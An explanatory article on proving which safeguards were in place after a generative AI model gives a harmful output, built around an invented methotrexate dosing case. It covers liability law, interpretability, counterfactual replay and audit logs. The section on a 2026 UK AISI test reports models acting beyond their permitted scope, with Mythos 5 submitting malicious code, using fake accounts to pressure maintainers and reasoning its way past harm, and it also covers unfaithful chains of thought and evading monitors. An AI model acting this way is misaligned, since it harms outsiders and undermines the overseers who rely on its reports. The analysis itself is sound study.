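# Accountability for harmful outputs of generative AI: showing which safeguards were in place and what that proves

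## What must a company show after its AI model produces a harmful output?

Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. An output is harmful when it contributes to injury, death, loss or damage to someone's reputation. The person harmed, a regulator or a court may then want the companies responsible to explain it. These are usually the developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users inside a product, though one company can be both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT.

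In an invented case, a man with rheumatoid arthritis is newly prescribed methotrexate, which patients with his condition take once a week. He has lost the leaflet, so he asks the chatbot on his pharmacy chain's website how often to take the tablets. The chatbot replies that he should take them every day. He does, and within a fortnight he is in hospital with methotrexate poisoning. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, and it rents the underlying model from an AI company, the developer.

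In a real suit like this one, a Florida pastor alleges that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Tone (2026) reports in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States.

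The man's lawyer can make three separate demands of the two companies. She can ask them to explain the output, including why the model wrote "day" and not "week". She can ask them to reconstruct the event, including what he typed, which version of the model replied, what settings it used, and whether a warning appeared on his screen. She can also ask them to show which safeguards (measures that should have prevented or limited such a reply) existed, which were running that evening, and how well they worked.

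A company may be able to meet one of these demands and not another, so it is a mistake to combine them, as people often do, into "tell us what happened". Reconstructing the event requires a log, which is a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, model version, settings and safeguard actions. Showing the safeguards requires design documents and test results, which a careful company will have. Explaining the output requires a science that is still incomplete. A company could hand over a perfect log and all its test results and still not know why the model produced "day", while another might have a good theory of the error but no record of whether its filter was switched on.

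### How a model arrives at a word

Older chatbots were easier to explain. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes rules-based programs, going back to ELIZA in 1966, that match a user's keywords against a script. If a customer types "store hours", a programmer's rule returns the store's hours. If such a program states a wrong dose, an engineer can find and fix the line that contains it.

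A large language model, the type of model behind current chatbots, contains no such line. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and keeps adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Suppose the reply to the man has got as far as "Take your tablets once every". The model computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

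p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature, which developers often let deployers adjust. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step engineers call sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

In a made-up example, the probabilities at T = 1 are 90% for "week", 6% for "day" and 4% for "month". If 10,000 patients send the same question, about 600 of them get "day". Halving T squares each probability before rescaling, so "day" drops to about 0.4%, or about 44 patients. With T close to zero, the software takes the top-scoring token every time. This removes chance but doesn't make the top-scoring token correct. If the model scored "day" highest, every patient would get the daily dose.

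Sampling also makes the error hard to catch afterwards. At T = 1, an investigator who asks the model the man's question twenty times has a 29% chance of never seeing "day".

Nobody wrote "day" into the program. The same code runs for a question about tablets as for one about tax, and the weights took their values from the training text as a whole. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely said a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He has written academic articles about trade secrets, and the statistical association may have been enough to produce the claim. They add that harmful behaviour can arise even when the training data contains no single problematic text. So the lawyer could search the developer's entire training set for a leaflet with the wrong dose and find nothing.

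### The layers of protection

Henderson and colleagues note that generative AI models rarely come with a theoretical guarantee that their outputs will be safe. Developers and deployers therefore layer several imperfect safeguards, roughly in the order they affect a conversation.

The first safeguard is training. After pretraining, the developer usually has people compare the model's answers and adjusts the weights to favour the ones they prefer. It also runs red-team exercises, in which testers write queries designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and then trains the model to refuse such queries. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) points out that researchers keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusals. Our patient received the harmful answer without using one. Better training would have made the model more likely to say "week",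 or trained it to refer dosing questions to a pharmacist.

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the software places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user. The pharmacy chain could have instructed the model never to state a dose and to refer customers to the counter. It could also have given the model the official leaflet to draw on. Because the model processes the system prompt as more text, even a clear instruction makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

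Classifiers are separate models that score messages for a type of risk and trigger an action, such as blocking a reply, when the score passes a threshold. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks the draft reply. In the methotrexate conversation, the user's question was innocent, so an input classifier would have let it through. An output classifier built to spot self-harm or weapons would also have let the reply through, and only one built to check doses could have caught the error. A company can therefore have many classifiers but none that checks for the error that occurred.

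The next safeguard is a warning, such as a line under the chat window telling users to check any dose with a pharmacist, which works only if somebody reads it. Account monitoring checks for patterns across a user's conversations. One question about tablets would reveal nothing, but if the man had come back on day six to ask about mouth ulcers and bruising, the two conversations together might have triggered an alert.

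The last layer is human escalation, which passes a flagged conversation to a person who can step in. It works only under a safety protocol, meaning written rules for which safeguards apply, who acts on a warning sign and when. Percy and d’Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, are sceptical of how companies use this layer. They imagine one therapist on call for many therapy chatbots, alerted whenever an output matches a list of red flags. The therapist has little real power over the conversations but takes the blame when one goes wrong.

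Control over these layers is split, typically along these lines:

| Layer | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chooses the data, the human ratings and the red-team tests | Little, unless the developer permits further fine-tuning |
| System prompt | May set default rules that deployers cannot remove | Writes the instructions for its own product |
| Input and output classifiers | Runs general ones on traffic through its servers | Can add specialised ones, such as a dose checker |
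| Warnings | Tells deployers about the model's known limits | Decides what users see, and where |
| Account monitoring | Often sees only the deployer's account | Knows the individual user and the user's history |
| Human escalation | Reviews suspected misuse of its service | Employs the staff who can reach the user |

If the deployer downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer's practical control mostly ends with training. Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that each company in this supply chain should be answerable for its own contribution, and that the developer should pass test results and documentation to the deployer. The danger is that neither company covers a particular risk. The pharmacy chain may have assumed that the developer's classifiers covered doses, while the developer assumed that any pharmacy would add its own check, so the lawyer will need evidence from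 both.

### What a claimant has to prove

Most such claims rest on negligence, strict product liability or both. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In nearly every American state, the claimant must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused harm, and that there was damage. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction for negligence involving a product, *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), omits duty because judges decide that point.

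None of these elements requires explaining why the model produced "day". Duty depends partly on what the companies could foresee, and red-team reports are evidence of that. To decide breach, the court compares their safeguards with what a reasonably careful company would have done. Proving causation means reconstructing the event to establish whether the man saw that reply and acted on it, and whether a dose checker would have stopped it. Hospital records prove the damage.

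Whether AI developers owe a duty of care is contested. According to an analysis in Lawfare, they, like other companies, owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. Tone, who writes for the free-speech organisation FIRE, relies instead on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a case similar to one involving a wrong medicine dose. Two mushroom hunters trusted an encyclopedia's descriptions, ate what they picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and Tone would extend that ruling to most chatbot advice.

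At least one court has been more willing to find a duty. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal judge in Florida found in 2025 that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable. The judge was ruling on whether the case could go forward and had not yet heard evidence. Even without *Garcia*, the pharmacy chain would be in a weak position to invoke *Winter*. Tone accepts that a duty is most likely where a professional or other trusted speaker has a special relationship with the listener, and a pharmacy answering its own customer about his prescription seems much more like such a speaker than like a publisher.

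Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) lists the three kinds of defect that California recognises: a fault in manufacture, a defective design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out one test for defective design, in which the jury decides whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected, including when the consumer misused it in a foreseeable way. The instruction covers companies that made, distributed or sold the product, so both the developer and the pharmacy chain could be defendants.

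In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) favors this route because it focuses on the product, so the court doesn't have to examine a developer's "often-opaque practices". The objection again rests on *Winter*, where the court treated a book's paper and binding as a product but not its ideas. Tone argues that a chatbot's words belong with the ideas. Claimants try to avoid this problem by challenging the system's design and putting less emphasis on the content of any one reply.

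In the United States, two further defences can end a case before anyone examines a safeguard: Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Courts have not settled how either applies to generative models, though early rulings have favoured claimants. In March 2026, a judge refused Meta the protection of Section 230 where its AI tool had allegedly written part of some fraudulent adverts, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The judge dismissed the suit on other grounds in June. The *Garcia* judge was "not prepared" to call chatbot output speech "at this stage", MTSU reported.

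### What is owed when no damages are due

If the man had mentioned the chatbot's reply to his pharmacist before taking a second tablet, and the pharmacist had corrected it, he would have been unharmed and had no claim for injury. Yet on the numbers above, 6% of the people who ask that question would still be getting the same wrong answer. Accountability, unlike liability, means that the companies would still owe somebody an explanation for the error.

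The company owes users an account of its safeguards because they have to decide whether to keep trusting the chatbot. Regulators can demand one even if no injured person has brought a claim. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, cites a Federal Trade Commission action against sellers of an app. The Commission alleged that they had deceptively advertised the app as able to detect melanoma from phone pictures of moles. A pharmacy chain that promoted its chatbot as a safe source of dosing advice could face similar questions about its evidence for that claim.

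The public's interest is in errors that no test predicted. Percy and d'Avila Garcez cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests before release and then behave unpredictably in use. They conclude that companies have to keep monitoring outcomes after release, and that users and outside groups need a working way to report failures.

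Information produced for these purposes is also used in lawsuits. NTIA expects it to help people who might otherwise never learn that an AI system had harmed them, and to help developers and deployers see which processes they could defend in court. The agency adds that such information does not replace liability rules. It quotes a warning from The Future Society, a policy organisation, about "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit mainly to escape liability.

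## Can anyone explain why the model produced that output?

The man's lawyer first asked why the model wrote "day" and not "week". An expert can search the model's training text, trace the computation that led to the word, read whatever the model wrote about its own reasoning, or rerun the conversation with something changed. Each approach gives a partial answer. Rerunning the conversation reveals the least about the inside of the model, but it comes closest to what a court needs to know.

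### Searching the training data

Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples most influenced a given output. Its classic tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought into machine learning from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The expert picks a quantity f, such as the log-probability of "day", and estimates how it would shift if one training document z had counted slightly more:

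influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for the model's prediction error on the document. Training on the document moves the weights in the direction −∇L. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data limits movement in that direction, and ∇f converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in f. A large positive number means the document made "day" more likely.

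H has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that worked for models of up to 52 billion weights. It found that influence was spread over many training passages, which suggests that a typical output doesn't come from a handful of memorised ones. The lawyer would also want to know what would have happened if the developer had left this leaflet out. But Bae and colleagues had shown in 2022 that influence scores for neural networks often match poorly with what happens when researchers remove a document and retrain.

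Searching for matching text is simpler. Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI built *OLMoTrace* (2025), which takes seconds to find passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in the trillions of tokens the model trained on. It works for the institute's own OLMo models because the institute publishes their training data. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an output. In the methotrexate reply, for example, "Take your tablets once every day" would match many leaflets, nearly all of them correct, for drugs that people do take daily.

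In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues took facts that an 8-billion-weight model could produce and looked for their origins in 160 billion tokens of training text. The passages that stated a fact were often different from those that made the model likelier to produce it when it trained on them for one more step. Keyword search was better at finding the first kind, and an influence-based method was better at finding the second.

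So attribution is most useful in a dispute when the output copies something, such as when a chatbot repeats a false accusation from a single web page. It could also show that a developer trained on a source it knew to be unreliable. It would probably show very little about a short, common phrase like the one in the man's reply. With most commercial models, only the developer has the training data to search.

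### Tracing the computation

A second group of methods examines the model's internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a more readable replacement network to imitate the model's internal steps using features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word, and discarded the weak links. This left a diagram of a possible route from the prompt to the answer. They tested the diagram on the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

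In one of their examples, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked the model for the one further symptom to check. The model's output was visual disturbances. The graph traced this output through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that they hadn't mentioned in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the output changed to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

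This is evidence about mechanism because the answer changed when the researchers intervened. In the man's case, the same method might show that features for everyday tablets had outweighed those for methotrexate. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a graph for even a short prompt could take a person hours to interpret. The replacement network also misses part of what the original computes. Anthropic has since released code that lets outsiders draw these graphs for models with downloadable weights. For a closed model, the claimant's expert would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

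If the expert does succeed, the court learns that the model confused methotrexate with an ordinary daily drug. That would help an engineer fix the fault, and it might defeat a claim that the error was a freak event. But it would not prove that a careful company could have prevented the error.

### Reading the model's own account

Current models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user can also ask a model afterwards why it gave an answer. These are different kinds of evidence because the chain of thought existed before the answer and may have contributed to it, while the model generates the later explanation without access to a record of its earlier computation.

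Lindsey and colleagues found a case where a model explained its own output incorrectly. Their graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 showed two paths working at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Chains of thought do better than this, but they also leave things out. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons for it. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

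In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they knew the cause and could check whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. They also trained a model in six settings where a shortcut earned full marks. The model learned to take the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2%.

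An expert who relied on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in that test would have missed the known cause three times out of four. The expert may also have no reasoning to read, since models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps. When there is a chain of thought, its contents can still matter a great deal. If the man's log showed reasoning that methotrexate is a weekly drug, followed by an instruction to take it daily, the lawyer could argue that any monitor reading the reasoning should have stopped the reply. Neither side could conclude much from a log without such a line.

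### Running the conversation again

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded interaction with one thing changed to see whether the output changes. It needs a log of the exact input, model version and settings. It also needs many runs, because the same input can produce different outputs.

Sampling accounts for most of this variation, but replies can differ even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

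The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. This usually doesn't affect the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and all the later text depends on that token. He rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 replies came out the same, though the software ran more slowly.

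Few services run that way. On an ordinary one, the word the man received could have depended on how many other people were using the chatbot at that moment, which a log of inputs, settings and outputs doesn't record. Even if the system were perfectly repeatable, a replay would show only how it answers one exact wording of the question. A single replay that produces "week" therefore proves almost nothing, but an expert can report how often "week" appears over many runs.

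Suppose the pharmacy chain owned a filter that checks doses and had left it switched off. The expert replays the man's conversation 200 times with the filter off and gets 18 harmful replies, then 200 times with it on and gets 2:

| | Harmful replies | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 18 of 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| Filter on | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

If the filter made no difference, a split this uneven would turn up by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. The filter works, then, on this conversation. The court's question is narrower: given that this man did get a harmful reply with the filter off, would he have escaped it with the filter on? The rates put a floor under the answer:

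(9% − 1%) / 9% ≈ 89%

The filter would prevent about eight of every nine harmful replies that occur without it. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so 89% is easily enough. The same formula gives more than 50% whenever the first rate is more than double the second. A US federal appeals court used that threshold in 1995, when it required families who blamed birth defects on the drug Bendectin to show that it more than doubled the risk.

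The company's expert would argue that the sample is too small. The estimated ratio is 9, but because the second group had only two harmful replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1, just above the threshold, to 38. Another thousand replays would cost very little and would narrow the interval, so neither side has much reason to stop at 200.

Because a dose filter reads finished replies, the expert can run it on the exact reply the man received and see whether it would have blocked it. Other safeguards, such as a different system prompt or better training, shape the reply as the model writes it, so the expert can only estimate how often the model would give such a reply with them in place.

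### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could break into simulated networks when it discovered that some had acted against real people and organisations. It disclosed this in August in its *Incident Report*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected to the test and used fake accounts to press the developers to accept it. They refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

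The investigators had a full record of what the model did but no explanation of why. The lawyer had the same problem, although a model working alone for days is very different from a pharmacy chatbot.

Several protections were missing when the test began. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic deploys with its generally released models were off. Some of the task instructions were also faulty because, according to XenoSpectrum, they put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour".

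AISI and Anthropic then each replayed the worst run. AISI's replay, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), started from the point where the model was about to submit the code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary so that the text doesn't exceed what the model can process. The team added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator responding to each action so that nothing reached the real internet. They also asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

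Anthropic also replayed the run without real internet access, but from several different points. Bot Mutiny reports that it edited the model's earlier reasoning in one set of replays to note that its actions might harm real people. In another, it edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. The results look contradictory at first:

| Investigator and change | Where the replay began | Attacked without the change | Attacked with it |
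|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: earlier reasoning notes possible harm to real people | Early in the run | 83% | 13% |
| Anthropic: transcript shows the developers are real | Middle or late in the attack | 98% | 95% |
| AISI: 16 edits indicating the maintainer is real and outside the test | Just before the code submission | All samples | All samples |
| AISI: the same edits plus a section saying not to attack | Just before the code submission | All samples | 3 of 25 (12%) |

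The starting point probably explains much of the difference. A thought about real victims made a large difference before the model had committed to the plan, while information about them made almost none afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's hypothesis is that a kind of "momentum" causes this. But one team changed the model's reasoning and the other changed its information, so timing may not fully explain the results. In a lawsuit, a company that wanted to show that its model responds to evidence of harm would start the replay early, and a claimant who wanted to show the opposite would start it late, so a court should ask both experts why they chose their starting points.

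The last row of the table shows that telling the model not to attack stopped 22 of 25 attacks, the biggest effect Järviniemi and colleagues found at that stage. Telling it who the maintainer was changed nothing. They still treat the result as worrying, because a model that attacks in 3 of 25 samples after being told not to is plainly unreliable. With so few samples, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, so such an instruction should not be the only safeguard.

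The direct questions also test how closely a model's own account matches its conduct. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in the replays. Six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. Depending on the model, the chain of thought considered possible harm in 11% to 57% of the replays in which the model attacked.

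When Mythos 5 did give reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, many were bad. For example, it took a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards completing tasks causes it. They concede that their evidence for this is indirect, since they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model.

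Neither set of results shows what the missing safeguards would have done. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic maintains that the production safeguards on its Fable 5 model would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI's replays can't test that, because the institute kept the cyber classifiers off throughout. A claimant would want the same transcript replayed with the classifiers on. That replay might not support Anthropic's claim. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier Mythos 5 incident in which, by Anthropic's analysis, one of its monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

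Comparing models can also help show whether a different design would have behaved better. AISI built 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 suspected one in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic credits better training with some of the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. The results therefore don't prove that Anthropic could build a safer model, and a claimant who argued that the next version had fixed the fault would face the same objection.

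Nobody has explained Mythos 5's conduct by tracing it through the weights, and the suspected cause in its training remains a hypothesis. A court could still learn a good deal from the replays. Causation in negligence generally depends on whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had done what it should have done, and a defective design claim often raises a similar question about a safer alternative. Both questions call for comparing two versions of events, which an expert can do without knowing why either turned out as it did, much as a drug trial can show that a medicine works before anyone understands how.

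### Is an unexplained error unforeseeable?

A developer could accept all this and still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Negligence only covers harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen. The developer would say that if the people who built the model can't explain its output even afterwards, nobody could have predicted it.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how this could protect everyone involved. The user can say they gave only a general instruction, the deployer that it didn't supervise each step, and the developer that it sold a general-purpose tool. The paper quotes the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote in 2004 that the maker of a learning machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". To keep this argument from succeeding, Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look at how the system observably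 operates, and especially that they treat its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care its makers met. The court would then return to examining the safeguards, which people chose and can explain.

A more direct reply is that foreseeing a harm doesn't require knowing its mechanism. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion nobody would have predicted. The House of Lords still held the employer liable for his burns, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. The pharmacy chatbot is an easier case. On the invented figures, 6% of patients who ask the man's question get "day". Anyone who has measured that rate can predict roughly how many patients will get that answer, though not which ones.

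In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the errors follow a calculable pattern. They consider lawyers who file briefs citing cases a chatbot invented. They reduce the model to a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next, and give it four kinds of content: neutral facts, correct law, a hard legal question and fabricated law. With the values they assign, the model repeats the facts, produces six units of correct law and then starts fabricating law. They conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk triggered by hard questions.

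The calculation doesn't support so strong a claim. Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that real models have many layers and heads, and they chose the numbers that represent each kind of content. The same arithmetic predicts fabrication even sooner for a prompt containing only the neutral facts, which undercuts the claim about hard questions. Their legal conclusion doesn't depend on the physics, though. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned lawyers whose brief cited six non-existent opinions. Those lawyers, like others in the early cases, pleaded that they hadn't known a chatbot could invent things. Since 2024, professional bodies have issued guidance telling lawyers to understand that risk, and the excuse has lost most of its force. It would be odd if the companies that build and sell the chatbots could still use it.

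The defence is stronger when the behaviour is new. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal evaluation, so before July 2026 it had no error rate to know. Much then depends on how a court describes the harm. It would have been hard to foresee that a model would invent supporters for its own malicious code, but much easier to foresee that a model with internet access, an unworkable task and no cyber safeguards might do something outside its limits. Under either description, a developer whose model did the same thing today would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

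A company might also not know its error rate because it never measured it. California already bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but they can still dispute what was foreseeable, which will often depend on how much testing a reasonable company would have done. If the pharmacy chain had put the man's question to its chatbot 50 times before launch, it would have had about a 95% chance of seeing "day" at least once. To have the same chance of catching an error that appears once in 100,000 replies, the company would need to think of the right question and ask it about 300,000 times.

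## Which records show what safeguards were running at the time?

An expert can replay the man's conversation only if somebody recorded it, together with the settings and filters around it. Companies often design their logs for billing customers and fixing crashes, so what survives may not be what a court needs. To reconstruct one reply, an outsider would need at least the following:

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
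|---|---|
| Full conversation, with times | What the man asked, what the chatbot replied, and whether he had mentioned anything worrying |
| Model version | Which model to replay, and what safety training it had |
| System prompt version | Whether the pharmacy chain had told the model not to state doses |
| Sampling settings | How often the chatbot would have given that answer |
| Memory and retrieved documents | What else the model was processing, such as notes from earlier chats or a leaflet for another drug |
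| Classifier versions, scores and thresholds | Whether a classifier missed the danger completely or came close to acting |
| Actions triggered, including what appeared on screen | Whether a warning reached the man |
| Human reviews | Who saw the conversation, when, and what they decided |
| Safety protocol in force that day | Whether staff broke the company's rules or followed bad ones |

Some of these records describe the conversation, and others describe the system around it. Companies are more likely to lose the system records, because they overwrite old settings and protocols with new ones. A lawyer who asks for "the safety protocol" in December may get the December version instead of the one in force when the conversation took place.

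A safeguard should also log an entry when it finds nothing. If the dose filter logs only the replies it blocks, a missing entry could mean that the filter passed the reply or that someone had switched the filter off.

### A score of 0.72

Suppose the pharmacy chain also runs an input classifier that scores each message from 0 to 1 for signs of a dangerous drug reaction. Under its safety protocol, any message that reaches the threshold goes to a duty pharmacist. In this version of the story, the man returns to the chatbot on his sixth day of tablets:

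| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June, 16:40 | An engineer raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 |
| 4 June, 19:02 | The chatbot tells the man to take methotrexate every day |
| 9 June, 21:14 | He writes that he has mouth ulcers and bruises easily, and the classifier scores the message 0.72 |
| 9 June, 21:14 | No alert goes out, and the chatbot recommends a mouthwash |
| 15 June | He goes into hospital |

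If the chain kept only the entries for 9 June, it can simply argue that the classifier was on, scored the message at 0.72, below the 0.80 threshold, and worked as designed. But the entry for 2 June shows that a week earlier the same message would have gone into a pharmacist's queue. The dispute is then about a particular person's decision to change the threshold and their reason for it. The lawyer can ask who approved the change, what tests they ran first, and whether the protocol let an engineer make it alone.

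The chain may have had good reasons to raise the threshold. Suppose that at 0.70 the classifier sent pharmacists 400 messages a day, 8 of them from patients in real danger, and the pharmacists had time to read 100. If they picked messages at random, they would have reached about 2 of those 8 patients. At 0.80 the classifier sends 90 messages a day, including 6 of the 8, and the pharmacists read them all. On these figures, raising the threshold tripled the number of endangered patients who got help.

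The review records also affect causation. If the old threshold had still applied and the pharmacists had picked messages at random, there would have been a one-in-four chance that anyone read the man's message, well short of "more likely than not". If they had started with the highest scores, they would never have reached his, at 0.72. The lawyer would do better to argue that the chain could have shown everyone who scored between 0.70 and 0.80 an automatic message telling them to ring a pharmacist at once, which would have needed no extra staff.

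### Making the records trustworthy

The chain holds the records that could make it lose the case, so the lawyer will want some assurance that nobody changed them after 15 June.

Time stamps show the order of events only if the clocks agree. The chain's servers and the developer's keep time separately, and if they differ by two minutes, a warning that appeared with the reply can seem to have come after it. Engineers avoid this by setting every clock from a common reference.

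Hashes reveal changes. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. With the common SHA-256 function, the fingerprint is 64 characters long, and changing one digit in the file, such as 0.80 to 0.70, gives a completely different one. Engineers can link the entries in a log by feeding each entry's hash into the next:

hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Editing the entry for 2 June changes every hash after it.

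That isn't enough while the chain controls the whole log, because it could edit the entry and recompute the later hashes in seconds. To make such changes detectable, the chain sends its latest hash every night to an outsider, such as an auditor or a time-stamping service. The outsider can't read the conversations from the hash. But if the chain later produces a log that doesn't match the hash deposited on 2 June, someone has altered the log.

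Hashing protects an entry only after it has been deposited. It can't show that the entry was accurate or that the software recorded everything. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 bundle*, the manual for a tool that packages logs for auditors, illustrates the second problem. The tool can produce a hashed archive for each month, but the only proof that no month is missing is an index of archives that the operator has to maintain.

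### Where the trail breaks

An accurate log may still not identify which version of a model was running. Percy and d'Avila Garcez point out that developers revise frontier models without publishing a schedule in advance. A deployer's software often requests a model by a general name, which the developer can switch to a newer version overnight, and the deployer's log shows the same name before and after the switch. Deployers can often choose a dated version that stays fixed, but developers eventually retire these versions too. After that, only the developer can run the replay, if it has kept the old weights.

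OpenAI says it normally removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, and the user may have deleted the chat long before anyone connected it with the injury. A screenshot can preserve the words, but it won't show the model version or the classifier's score.

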